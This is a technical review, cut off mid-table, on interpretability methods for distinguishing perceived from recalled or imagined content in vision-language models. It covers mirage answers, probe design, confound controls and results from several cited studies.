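# Telling Recalled or Imagined Content from Perceived Input inside Neural Networks

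## Present, recalled and imagined inputs in a neural network

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. When such a model processes a photograph of a dog, its internal activity carries information about a dog. The activity can carry similar information without a photograph, because the model learned about dogs in training or because a user has asked it to imagine one. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, try to tell these cases apart by measuring and altering the activity.

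Telling recalled or imagined content from perceived input is useful in practice because models sometimes name an object that is absent from a picture (an object hallucination) or describe a picture they never received (a mirage answer). These answers may be worded just like correct ones. Related problems arise in language models, which take only text, and in world models, which predict how an environment will change.

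### From a photograph and a question to an answer

*Did I See It or Think It* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma-3-27B, a vision-language model from Google, as its main test case. Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a dog on a lawn and asks, "What animal is this?" Training has already fixed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms any input, so they stay the same from one question to the next. The model computes everything described below anew for each question.

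The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A separate network, the image encoder, turns the photograph into 256 vectors, called image tokens, which are placed in a row with the text tokens. Each token's place in the row is its position. Some models, such as Gemma 3, also put special marker tokens before and after the image, though the older LLaVA-1.5 does not, according to *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026).

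The row of vectors then passes through a transformer, in this case one with 62 layers. At every position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it:

$$h_t^{(L+1)} = h_t^{(L)} + u_t^{(L)}$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the vector at position $t$ on entering layer $L$, and $u_t^{(L)}$ is what the layer adds to it. Part of $u_t^{(L)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and part comes from a block that works on each position separately. An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one position, and investigators record and change these activations.

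Attention carries information about the dog from the image tokens to the positions of the question and then to the position where the answer begins. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues located part of this transfer by replacing a real picture's image tokens with those of a blank gray picture, starting at different layers, and checking whether the real picture still interfered with a second task. Replacing the tokens from layer 15 onward removed the interference, but replacing them from layer 25 onward was too late because the text positions had already taken up the interfering information.

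After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. It selects "dog", appends it to the row and runs again. From then on, "dog" is part of the input, although the model produced it.

### Content and source

Suppose that an investigator finds a representation of a dog in the activations just before the answer. The *content* of an internal state is what it represents, here a dog. Its *source* is where that content came from, and the same content can have quite different sources:

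- There is a dog in the photograph.
- There is no photograph, but the text mentions something that barks, and the weights link "barks" to dogs.
- The user has written "imagine a dog".
- An experimenter has added a "dog" direction to the activations.

A concept direction of this last kind is a vector that represents one concept. To estimate one, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of the message "Tell me about [concept]". They then subtracted the average activation for 50 messages that each replaced the concept with an unrelated word, and scaled the result to length one.

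A *perception-like* representation is an internal state whose content comes from the network's current input. The content of a *recall-like* representation comes from the network's weights or its own computation, while the thing represented is absent from the input. These terms describe causes and imply nothing about experience or consciousness. The photograph produces a perception-like representation, and the barking is a recall-like one. "Imagine a dog" is harder to classify because the input contains the word "dog" but not the animal's appearance. A state that represents the word is perception-like, while one that represents floppy ears is recall-like. The added direction fits neither term because the experimenter supplied its content.

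A model can receive an image and still answer from the wording of the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. This comparison is only a behavioral proxy for reliance on the image, because the answer given with the image does not show how the model reached it. Similarly, if a user supplies a passage that was also in the training data, the model could take a fact from either source. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares internal states with and without such passages, and treats a passage's presence in the training data as showing only that the model could have answered from memory.

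*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "represents" that are current in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. On the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter notion requires that the information be useful for the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. The loosest notion works well for the dog in the photograph, since an investigator can vary the picture and see whether the state varies with it. Baker and colleagues point out that this notion is hard to apply to imagined things, because it is unclear what sensory data the state would depend on. To claim that a state represents an imagined dog, an investigator therefore has to use one of the stricter notions and show that the state has the format of a known dog representation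 or has a dog-related effect on the output.

### What "absent" can mean

Recall-like representations concern absent things, and a thing can be absent in several ways.

| Sense of "absent" | Example | What can supply the content |
|---|---|---|
| Never shown | A user asks about the dog's breed but attaches no photograph | The weights and the wording of the question |
| Shown earlier | A dog photograph opened the conversation; the current photograph shows a car | Earlier positions, if the model can still attend to them |
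| Named but not pictured | The caption mentions a dog; the photograph shows a horse | The text |
| Predicted but not yet observed | A dog runs behind a fence, and a world model predicts where it will come out | The network's own prediction |

A finding about one of these cases need not hold for another, and even "never shown" covers more than one situation. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 visual questions without their images, either without comment or with a note that the image was missing and an instruction to guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three benchmarks. The paper takes this as a hint that the model has different operating modes. This interpretation goes somewhat beyond the accuracy figures, since the instruction may also change how the model chooses an answer, but the drop is reason enough to test the two conditions separately.

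Delay also affects how well models identify the source of a word. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six language models either a complete pair of words or only the first word, with a request to supply the second. They then asked whether the second word had come from outside or from the model. When the question came within the same trial, all six models identified their own words correctly every time. When the questions came after a whole block of pairs, average accuracy was 47.6% for the models' own words and 66.4% for supplied ones. Self-generated words were thus easier to identify than supplied ones in the immediate test but harder in the delayed test.

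### Reality monitoring

Psychologists had studied the human version of this problem long before. In *Fact and fantasy*, Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977) credited John Locke with observing that the contents of the mind come from events both in the world and in the mind. They examined how well people remember the frequency of each. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a model of reality monitoring, their term for deciding whether a remembered event was perceived or imagined.

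Their central proposal, as Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988) explain in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, was that people usually infer a memory's source later from its sensory and contextual detail, its meaning, and its record of the mental operations that went into it. On this model, a memory usually does not encode its source directly when it forms. A memory of watching a film tends to have more detail about place, time and particular scenes, while a memory of a pure fantasy tends to contain more about the effort of making it up.

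If people use the remembered effort of imagining to tell imagination from perception, they should confuse the two more often when the imagining was easy. Finke and colleagues tested this with halves of symmetrical figures. Twenty-four students rated how hard it was to complete each figure in the mind, with 5 meaning very difficult. Ratings averaged 1.86 for figures symmetrical about a vertical axis and 2.50 for those symmetrical about a horizontal axis. Another 96 people then saw some figures whole and some as halves, and half of these people were told to imagine the missing parts. The imagining group was later worse than the control group at identifying which vertical figures had appeared whole, but the groups did not differ on the horizontal ones. The result fits this explanation, although Finke and colleagues acknowledge that the easier images may also have been more detailed, which would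 also cause confusion.

A network need not work as human memory does, since the marker tokens around an image are a sort of label. To test how much models depend on these markers, Hua and colleagues paired photographs with captions that did not match and asked for the content of one or the other. They scored selectivity from 1, where every usable answer comes from the requested input, to −1, where every one comes from the other input. In the three models they examined most closely, removing the markers lowered selectivity, but not to zero, and swapping them did not reverse the answers. The models relied more on the character of the content than on its label, which is close to what Johnson and Raye proposed for people. But both sources were present in the input, so the experiment does not show that a network can separate either from something it recalls.

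### How a network could mark source

Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is a sum

$$h_t^{(L)} = a\,v_{\text{dog}} + b\,s + r$$

where $v_{\text{dog}}$ is a direction for the content, $s$ a direction for the source, and $r$ everything else. The network could then mark source by the place where the dog component appears (the layer $L$ or the position $t$), by its strength $a$, or by the separate component $b\,s$.

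If a network marks the source of content by where it represents that content, a pictured dog should appear at the image positions or in certain layers, and a recalled dog somewhere else. A probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from activations) would then detect the dog at a given place for one source and miss it for the other. Images and text do start out distinct, since Hua and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate image tokens from caption tokens perfectly before the first layer of the language model. But attention then moves information between positions. Once information about the dog has reached the position where the answer begins, an investigator can still trace its route through the earlier layers, while the later layers can use only the activations they receive.

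Under the strength hypothesis, perceived and recalled dogs share one direction, and the perceived dog normally gives the larger value of $a$. A decoder trained on seen dogs should then work on imagined ones, with weaker output. A faint or blurred dog should be mistaken for an imagined one, and an unusually strong recalled dog for a seen one. People make similar errors. Finke and colleagues cite earlier work in which vivid imagers were especially likely to overestimate how often they had seen pictures. In networks, raw size is a poor measure of strength. In Gemma-3-27B the raw concept vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues express the strength of an added direction as a fraction of the activation's length. The model reported the added concept as visible in 0% of trials when that fraction was 0.1 and in 51% when it was 0.4.

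If source had its own direction, the same signal would accompany dogs, pizzas and zebras. A source probe trained on some objects should then work on others, and changing $b$ should change the apparent source but not the content. The nearest evidence again comes from Hua and colleagues, who trained two vectors, one to add to the image and one to the caption, so that a model asked about one would report the other. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, adding vectors to the marker tokens pushed selectivity close to −1 across a broad range of layers, though the effect weakened in later layers. Because the vectors were optimized to produce this error, the result shows that source can be steered this way. It doesn't show whether the network uses such a direction without intervention, or whether one exists for recalled content.

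The network may also not mark source at all. In that case, no probe should beat chance once the content and all other cues are equal, and any correct statement about source would be a guess from context. Training does not obviously prevent this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) considers training data in which every question comes with a relevant image. If a model that ignores the images can come within a small margin of the lowest possible training loss, then training loss alone is not enough to distinguish it from a model that uses them. The loss also doesn't measure what either model does when the image is missing. This argument concerns whether answers depend on the image, and a model could track source without direct pressure to do so. Still, it removes one reason to assume that ordinary training must produce a marker. A failed probe would not prove that there is no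 marker, since the marker may lie in another layer or in a form the probe cannot read.

Nothing rules out a mixture, and investigators have four main methods for finding out:

- Probing shows whether someone can read source or content from the activations, and leaves open whether the network uses it.
- Cross-decoding, which trains a decoder on one condition (seen objects) and tests it on another (imagined ones), shows whether the two conditions share a format.
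- Activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, shows whether the activations at a given place affect the output.
- Concept injection, which adds a concept direction while the model runs, shows how the model treats content whose source the experimenter knows, including whether it can keep an injected "thought" apart from its text input, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked.

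## Designing a comparison that varies the source and keeps the content fixed

All four methods compare runs of a model. A comparison can reveal a mark of source only if the runs have the same content, such as a dog, but differ in where it came from. Work on mirage answers suggests that researchers can seldom infer the source from the model's answers alone, although that would be easier.

### What a model's answers leave open

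Mohammad Asadi, Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues named the mirage effect in *MIRAGE* (March 2026). They count a description of a missing image as a mirage only if it expresses no doubt.

To measure the effect, the team built Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, and sent the questions without the images. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates. GPT-5 judged the responses and flagged any that mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses it did not flag. Rates averaged over 60% across models that included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Most models reached 90–100% when the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. Because the judge looked only for doubt, the rates may include some confident answers that don't describe any image. Many answers were very specific,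 though. When asked about a tissue slide that wasn't provided, GPT-5 said the tissue was kidney, citing its glomeruli, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was heart muscle, citing its branching fibers.

Mirage answers can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six visual benchmarks with and without the images, then divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, and the figures for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. These ratios are not corrected for chance. One of the benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would still keep 71% of its accuracy.

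The team trained Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, the model beat every image-using system in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on questions from the same benchmark gave it an advantage, but it could only have used their wording. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Neither a correct answer nor a plausible visual justification therefore establishes that the content came from an image.

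GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when it was prompted to guess, which is the closest these experiments come to evidence about a model's internal state. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the instruction to guess in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that without the instruction the model exploits hidden patterns in the questions, which it misses when it guesses cautiously.

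The fall justifies treating the two prompts as separate conditions, but it does not show that the model has a separate internal mode. The added text included a notice that the image was gone and requests for a best guess and a reason, any of which could have changed the answers. Smaller prompt changes also have effects. Gemini-3-Pro scored higher without images when the prompt contained the benchmark's name, and a useful hint is enough to explain that. Asadi and colleagues call their account of the mechanism inferential. Activations would provide better evidence. If there is a separate mode, the activations in an unannounced no-image run should resemble those in a run with an image more than those in a guessing run, even after controlling for wording.

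### Crossing two objects with two sources

A probe trained to distinguish activations recorded with an image from those recorded without one would succeed for trivial reasons. Gemma 3's 256 image tokens push the end of a 20-token question from position 20 to around position 276. The probe could use this difference in length, or any trace of the image tokens that attention has carried forward. It would do just as well with a photograph of an empty lawn, so its accuracy would not be evidence about how the model represents dogs.

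A better design crosses two objects with two sources. In this hypothetical example, every trial has one photograph, one five-word sentence and the question "Which animal is it?"

| | Dog | Zebra |
|---|---|---|
| **Shown** | Photograph of a dog; "The animal is pictured here" | Photograph of a zebra; "The animal is pictured here" |
| **Recalled** | Photograph of a car; "The animal barks at strangers" | Photograph of a car; "The animal has black stripes" |

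The columns differ in content and the rows differ in source. If source has its own direction in the network's activations, a probe trained to tell the rows apart in the dog column should also tell them apart in the zebra column.

Suppose the network's activations encode only which animal a trial involves, not whether the animal was shown or recalled. The investigator has many photographs of dogs and many written clues about zebras. A probe trained on these trials will learn the rule "dog means shown, zebra means recalled".

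| Trials | Shown dog | Shown zebra | Recalled dog | Recalled zebra | Correct under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The probe reaches 90% accuracy on the unbalanced trials without detecting source, by labeling every dog as shown and every zebra as recalled. Computing accuracy separately for each of the four cells would reveal the problem, because the probe would score 100% on shown dogs and recalled zebras and 0% on recalled dogs and shown zebras.

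Giving each cell the same number of trials does not remove every confound. If 45 of the 50 trials in each shown cell have long prompts, but only 5 of the 50 in each recalled cell do, the rule "long means shown" is right in 90% of the trials in every cell. Comparing accuracy across cells would therefore not expose the confound.

A design can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within its parts. Suppose the first half of an experiment contains 45 shown dogs, 5 shown zebras, 5 recalled dogs and 45 recalled zebras, and the second half swaps the 45s and 5s. Each cell has 50 trials in total, but a probe trained on the first half and tested on the second will be right only 10% of the time. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on brain imaging, describes this kind of mismatch between design and analysis as a cause of accuracies systematically below chance. An investigator who sees below-chance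 accuracy should check the splits before drawing conclusions about the network.

The remedy in that paper's title is to run the same analysis on the suspected confound. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* gives an example. The researchers predicted drinking from brain scans and suspected that sex and recruitment site were confounds. They tested whether each variable predicted drinking and whether the scans predicted each variable. The equivalent for a network is to predict "shown" or "recalled" from prompt length alone, and to predict prompt length from the activations. If both predictions succeed, length could account for the probe's accuracy.

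The example above still has a flaw, since "pictured" occurs only in shown trials and "barks" only in recalled ones. A better design uses many different sentences and tests the probe on wordings it was not trained on. Putting the barking clue into every dog trial would remove the difference in wording, but the shown dog would then have two sources.

Studies of human imagery add a condition in which people imagine something different from what they are trying to see. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, 102 people looked for a faint striped pattern, a grating, in moving noise while imagining the same grating, a grating at right angles to it, or nothing. They reported a grating more readily when they imagined the matching one than when they imagined nothing. The mismatched condition fell between these two, and its difference from the matching condition narrowly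 missed significance (p = 0.0502). It is meant to separate the effect of imagining a particular thing from the effect of imagining anything at all. A network version would pair the dog photograph with a clue about a dog, a clue about a zebra, or no clue.

The most common confounds, with a control for each, are these:

| Difference that accompanies source | What a probe could read instead | Control |
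|---|---|---|
| Length and position | Where the last token stands | The same number of tokens in the same order |
| Presence or type of image | Whether there is an image, or whether it is black or noisy | A real photograph in every trial |
| Mix of objects | Dog or zebra | Equal cells, in every training and test split |
| Background | The lawn and leash around a pictured dog | The same scenes with and without the object |
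| Prompt wording | "Pictured" or "barks" | Many wordings, some kept for the test |
| Answer | An upcoming refusal or hedge | The same answer word in both rows |
| Difficulty | Low confidence about recalled items | Items of equal difficulty, and some degraded photographs |

### Choosing what stands in for the missing object

The recalled row in the example uses a photograph of a car, but it could use no image, a blank image or noise. Leaving out the image shifts the position of every later token. A blank image keeps the positions the same, but its black or gray rectangle is also perceived content. Noise has more variation than a blank image but looks nothing like a photograph. A wrong photograph looks normal but adds a competing object.

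Models respond very differently to these conditions. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose driving actions from frames of a simulated road, then repeated the prompt with a gray frame, random pixels, a frame from another scene or no image. The small model SmolVLM chose the same action as with the true frame 90.3% of the time when given a gray frame, but only 9.7% of the time when given no image. Its choices therefore depended mostly on whether it received an image, and testing only the no-image condition would have wrongly suggested that they depended heavily on what the image showed. MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose "stop" for every gray, random-pixel or missing frame and "slow" for 142 of 144 real ones, with no reliable relation to the distance of the car ahead.

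The team also sent every true frame twice, and Kimi-K3 repeated its answer for only 21% of these identical pairs. Its answer changed for 77% of frames when gray replaced the road. That is no more than its ordinary inconsistency, so it isn't evidence that the answers depend strongly on the image.

On a test of possessive words in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.703 with no image to 0.633 with an empty image and 0.266 with an unrelated one. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose across the same conditions, from 0.391 to 0.422 and 0.484. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gave models the option of answering "unknown". Gemma-3-12B gave that answer for 9% of images that were three-quarters black, but for 78% of images with heavy noise mixed in. A probe that learns "absent" from noisy images may therefore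 be detecting that the picture is unreadable.

Removing just the object from a photograph is more precise, but it leaves the background. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, then asked whether the original object was present. Six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. Those answers could come from the weights, which link a scene to its usual objects, or from traces of the object that the editing left. The edited photograph is a useful recalled condition only if the investigator can rule out such traces.

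Researchers with access to a model's internals can keep the image positions and replace their vectors. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tried zeros, the repeated embedding of a space or line break, and random vectors. The choice of filler also matters here. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5 by contrasting its normal predictions with predictions made without usable visual features. Zeros and a learned null vector gave similar benchmark scores (3.55 and 3.48), and both worked better than shuffled features (3.22) or random noise (3.15). The paper suggests that partial visual information weakens the contrast, which could explain the result for shuffled features but fits pure noise less well.

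Some findings depend less on the choice. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares noise, black, and white images in a patching experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B. For questions about relations and locations, the rate of recovered answers varied by less than one percentage point. For recognition, the rate was 81.9% with noise and 91.7% with black or white.

A network experiment could make noise a fairer control by blending the dog into the noise image used as the absent condition. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* took a similar approach with human participants, who imagined a grating while watching moving noise. On the last trial, a real grating slowly appeared in that noise, so trials with and without a real grating otherwise looked alike.

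### Blank and wrong images before and after training

Alfaj Uddin Ahmed, Md. Shaown Miah and colleagues compared blank and wrong images in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026). They asked a model each question once with each of four images: the correct one, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same domain (another chest X-ray, for example) and a wrong one from a different domain. A judge model received a caption of the image given to the tested model. It accepted a response to an invalid image if the response pointed out the problem or described what the image showed. It counted all other responses as mirages, along with any that claimed the missing subject was present.

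The team then trained the models to decline questions paired with invalid images. In a preliminary stage, they adjusted the component that converts image features into tokens, so that each question matched its own image better than other images. In the main stage, which they call support completion, they paired each question with each of the four images. The target was the correct answer for the valid image and a refusal for the other three. They applied the method to ten models, producing 15 trained versions. On 1,000 held-out questions, the mirage rate across the three invalid images fell from between 0.450 and 0.882 to between 0.029 and 0.181.

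The averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show how much the three conditions differ:

| Invalid image | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong, different domain | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong, same domain | 0.375 | 0.244 |

Black images produced the most mirages before training and the fewest afterward. A model can recognize a black image without reading the question, but it can reject another chest X-ray only by comparing the image with the question. A test with fewer kinds of training image supports this explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues trained on only valid and black images, mirages on black images disappeared, but the rate on both kinds of wrong image rose to 0.916, from 0.372 and 0.246 in the untrained model. Training on valid images alone raised it about as much. The model had learned to refuse black images but not to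 notice missing evidence in general. A probe trained with black images as its only absent condition could likewise learn to detect only blackness.

The judge overestimated mirages. Its labels gave a rate of 0.390 on a sample where human labels gave 0.246. The two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to same-domain images but only 13 of 140 responses to black ones, so the same-domain rates are less certain. The trained Qwen model also declined 14.8% of valid questions, up from 2.6%. A general reluctance to answer does not explain the improvement, however, because training the model to refuse unanswerable text questions about valid images left the mirage rate at 0.773.

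For the two-by-two design, a wrong photograph is the best default because it preserves the length and ordinary appearance of the input. With more objects in the experiment, each photograph can appear in both rows. A photograph of a car is then irrelevant in a dog trial but shows the relevant object in a car trial, so no photograph identifies the source. The probe might still learn to detect a conflict between picture and text. Testing it on recalled trials with a blank image, which was not used in training, would help rule this out.

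### Position, wording, concepts and baselines

The last position before the answer is a better place to record than the image tokens, where the shown and recalled rows differ simply because one image contains a dog and the other a car. This position can hold the same token at the same index in every trial, and it can attend to both the photograph and the sentence. The recording has to come before the first word of the answer, because after that "dog" is part of the input in both rows.

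The answers should also have the same wording. If recalled trials often lead to "I can't see an animal", a probe may detect the coming refusal rather than the source of the content. de Curtò and colleagues found a model whose outputs clearly depended on whether the frame was real or gray (an association of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1). The association vanished when they counted only usable driving decisions, because the model had given unusable replies to 54 of 144 gray frames and only 1 of 144 real ones.

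Asking the model to answer in one word avoids most of these differences, but it may change the behavior under study. Ahmed and colleagues found that an instruction to answer directly doubled the untrained Qwen model's mirage rate, from 0.447 to 0.899. All four cells should therefore include the one-word instruction, and the result may not hold without it.

Keeping only the trials in which the model answers "dog" also tends to leave the easier recalled trials. An investigator can keep an item only if the model answers it correctly from both sources, and can add blurred photographs to see whether the probe classifies them as recalled. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images more heavily, the share that a model with support-completion training declined rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. If a source probe similarly classifies more photographs as recalled as blur increases, it may be responding to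 the strength or clarity of the content. That result would fit the hypothesis that networks mark source by strength, but it would equally fit a probe that has learned to detect difficulty.

The test set should share no concepts, photographs or clues with the training set. Ahmed and colleagues grouped 4,746 questions into 3,141 clusters that shared an image or an identical question, and assigned whole clusters to training or testing. They also retrained with one of their ten domains left out at a time. The mirage rate on the left-out domain averaged 0.090, close to the 0.085 they got when training on all domains. A source probe can be tested in the same way by training it on dogs and zebras and testing it on pizzas.

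Text-only baselines show how well models can answer from the wording alone. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models without images averaged over 95% on questions about ordinary pictures and did far worse on questions about counterintuitive ones. Perception and expectation are hard to separate with an ordinary picture because both supply the same content. They can be separated with a picture of a blue banana, since the image shows blue while the model's weights supply yellow.

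Asadi and colleagues filter out every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Ahmed and colleagues calculated that if five models guessed at random, at least one would correctly answer 69.9% of their multiple-choice questions, more than the 61.0% that at least one of five real models answered correctly without images. On open-ended questions, which are hard to answer by luck, the real models' figure was 17.5%. Filtering also selects questions whose text leads the models to expect a wrong answer. After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

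It is therefore safer to keep all the questions and report the baseline next to the main result. Running each question without its image shows what the model can answer from the text, and *Mirage Probes* uses such runs to label answers for its probes. An experiment on source also needs a classifier that predicts "shown" or "recalled" from only the words of the prompt. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network marks source.

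## Training probes to tell grounded from ungrounded answers

An answer is grounded if the model took its content from the image it received, and ungrounded if the content came from elsewhere, such as the weights or the wording of the question. The simplest way to look for this difference in the activations is to train a linear probe on a controlled set of runs.

### The linear probe

A linear probe converts an activation $h$ into a probability:

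$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The label $y=1$ could stand for "ungrounded". The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. If the weighted sum plus $b$ is 0, the probability that $y=1$ is 50%, and if it is 2, the probability is 88%. Training, which is ordinary logistic regression, changes only $w$ and $b$, not the network. If the probe classifies new examples well, the two classes differ along at least one direction in activation space, which is what we would expect if source had its own direction.

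The procedure has six steps:

1. Label each answer as grounded or ungrounded, using a rule that does not involve the activations.
2. Run the model and save its activations at chosen layers and positions.
3. Split the examples by question or concept into training, validation and test sets, so that no question has versions in two sets.
4. Train one probe per layer and use the validation set to choose among them.
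5. Train a classifier on the text alone, with the same split.
6. Test the finished probe on a dataset that played no part in its training.

The splits matter because an activation in a large model contains thousands of numbers, and a linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Choosing the best layer by its test score also inflates the result. If an investigator tests 1,000 independent, useless probes on 100 examples, half of them grounded, a typical probe will score about 50%, but the best will score about 66% by luck.

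### Labels and recordings in *Mirage Probes*

Daniel Ben-Levi, Judah Goldfeder and colleagues carried out most of these steps in *Mirage Probes* (June 2026). To find out whether a model given an image may still answer as if it had none, they labeled each answer it gave with the image by comparing it with the answer it gave without the image.

| Label | Answer without the image | Comparison with the with-image answer |
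|---|---|---|
| Mirage-like | Answers the question | Same answer, in similar words (cosine similarity above 0.7) |
| Non-mirage-like | Expresses uncertainty about the missing image or declines | None |
| Ambiguous (left out) | Answers the question | Different answer or different words |

An answer is still labeled "mirage-like" if the model read pneumonia from the X-ray but would also have guessed it from the question. The probes' accuracy also applies only to the clearer cases, because the ambiguous ones were left out. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried two other labeling schemes, including one that counted ambiguous answers as mirages, and rejected them after probe accuracy fell substantially. The rejected labels were harder to predict, but they may not have been less correct.

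To keep the probe from learning topics, the team had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. If the answers to the five versions included both labels, the team kept one answer of each kind as a contrastive pair, with the same image and nearly the same question. This left 738 examples for Qwen3-VL-32B and 164 for Ovis2.5-2B, from three benchmarks: VQA-RAD (radiology), MMMU-Pro (college subjects) and MedXpertQA (expert medicine). The team dropped a third model and a fourth benchmark because they yielded too few non-mirage answers.

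They then fed each whole conversation, including the model's answer, back through the model. They recorded activations at four sites in every layer: the residual stream, the output of the attention step, the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention), and the output of the block that processes each position separately. In most tests they averaged the activations over the words of the answer, so the probe had access to both the answer's wording and whatever preceded it.

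The team found no signal in the image encoder. If the encoder processes only the image, it could not have produced a signal for the contrastive pairs, because both members of a pair have the same image.

They trained four types of probe:

- A logistic probe uses the activations from one layer or component.
- A two-layer network can also learn nonlinear rules.
- A concatenated probe is a logistic probe that uses all layers at once.
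- A difference probe is a logistic probe that uses $\Delta h = h^{\text{img}} - h^{\emptyset}$, the activation with the image minus the activation without it.

The text baseline was Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word or word pair in the answer as a separate clue. The table gives accuracies for training on contrastive pairs, with the probes applied to the residual stream. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

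| Model and benchmark | Logistic probe | Difference probe | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 76.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen, all three | 61.2% | 77.4% | 52.2% |
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis, all three | 72.2% | 91.8% | 64.9% |

On VQA-RAD, the logistic probe beats the text baseline by 13 points in both models. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen's margin is only three points. The test sets had at most 100 examples, so an accuracy near 60% on a single split has a standard error of about five points. Averaging over several splits reduces this error, but the team also reported whichever method of averaging over tokens did best on held-out data, which biases the figures upward.

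In Ben-Levi and colleagues' results, the logistic probe beat Naive Bayes for every combination of model, benchmark and site except one, though they state that it did so for all of them. The exception is Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the probe on the position-by-position block scored 63.3% and Naive Bayes on the text scored 66.7%, with only 18 contrastive examples.

The Naive Bayes text baseline also leaves out the question. "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" makes a missing image more obvious than "Is pneumonia present?" does, so it may be more likely to produce a refusal and hence a non-mirage label. Attention can carry the phrase "this X-ray" to the answer's positions, where the probe, unlike Naive Bayes, would detect it. A classifier trained on the paraphrased questions would show how much of the 72.0% the question's wording explains.

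### The difference probe and its label

The difference probe's 96.0%, which looks like the strongest result, may be partly circular. The label depends on the model's answer without the image, and the probe receives activations from a run without the image.

How serious this is depends on which text the no-image activations cover, which *Mirage Probes* does not specify. If they cover the model's own no-image answer, the activations for every non-mirage example include the statement of uncertainty that determined its label. Mirage-like examples, by definition, have similar words in both runs, so $\Delta h$ should be small for them and large for refusals, and the probe could succeed by measuring how different the two texts are. If the activations instead cover the with-image answer, fed back without the image, the leak is smaller, but the activations could still reveal that the model was inclined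 to refuse.

The comparison with Naive Bayes is also uneven, because that classifier was given only the answer produced with the image. A text classifier given both answers could apply the labeling rule and score close to 100%. The difference probe therefore has limited use as a detector, because anyone who has run the model without the image can compare the two answers directly.

One useful check would be to train a probe on $h^{\emptyset}$ alone. If it is as accurate as the difference probe, the with-image activations add nothing. Another would be to record both activations at the end of the question, before the answer begins. Until someone runs these checks, the logistic probe is better evidence because it uses only the run with the image. Its accuracy is well above chance on VQA-RAD but modest elsewhere.

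### Where nonlinear probes do better

On contrastive pairs, the two-layer network was about as accurate as the logistic probe (72.4% versus 72.0% for Qwen on VQA-RAD). Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the probed model represents mirage behavior linearly.

They also trained probes on a larger dataset that did not require matched pairs, and there the results for Qwen differ:

| Qwen, unmatched examples | Logistic | Two-layer network | Concatenated | Naive Bayes |
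|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 61.4% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 77.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.1% | 76.4% | 72.9% | 81.5% |
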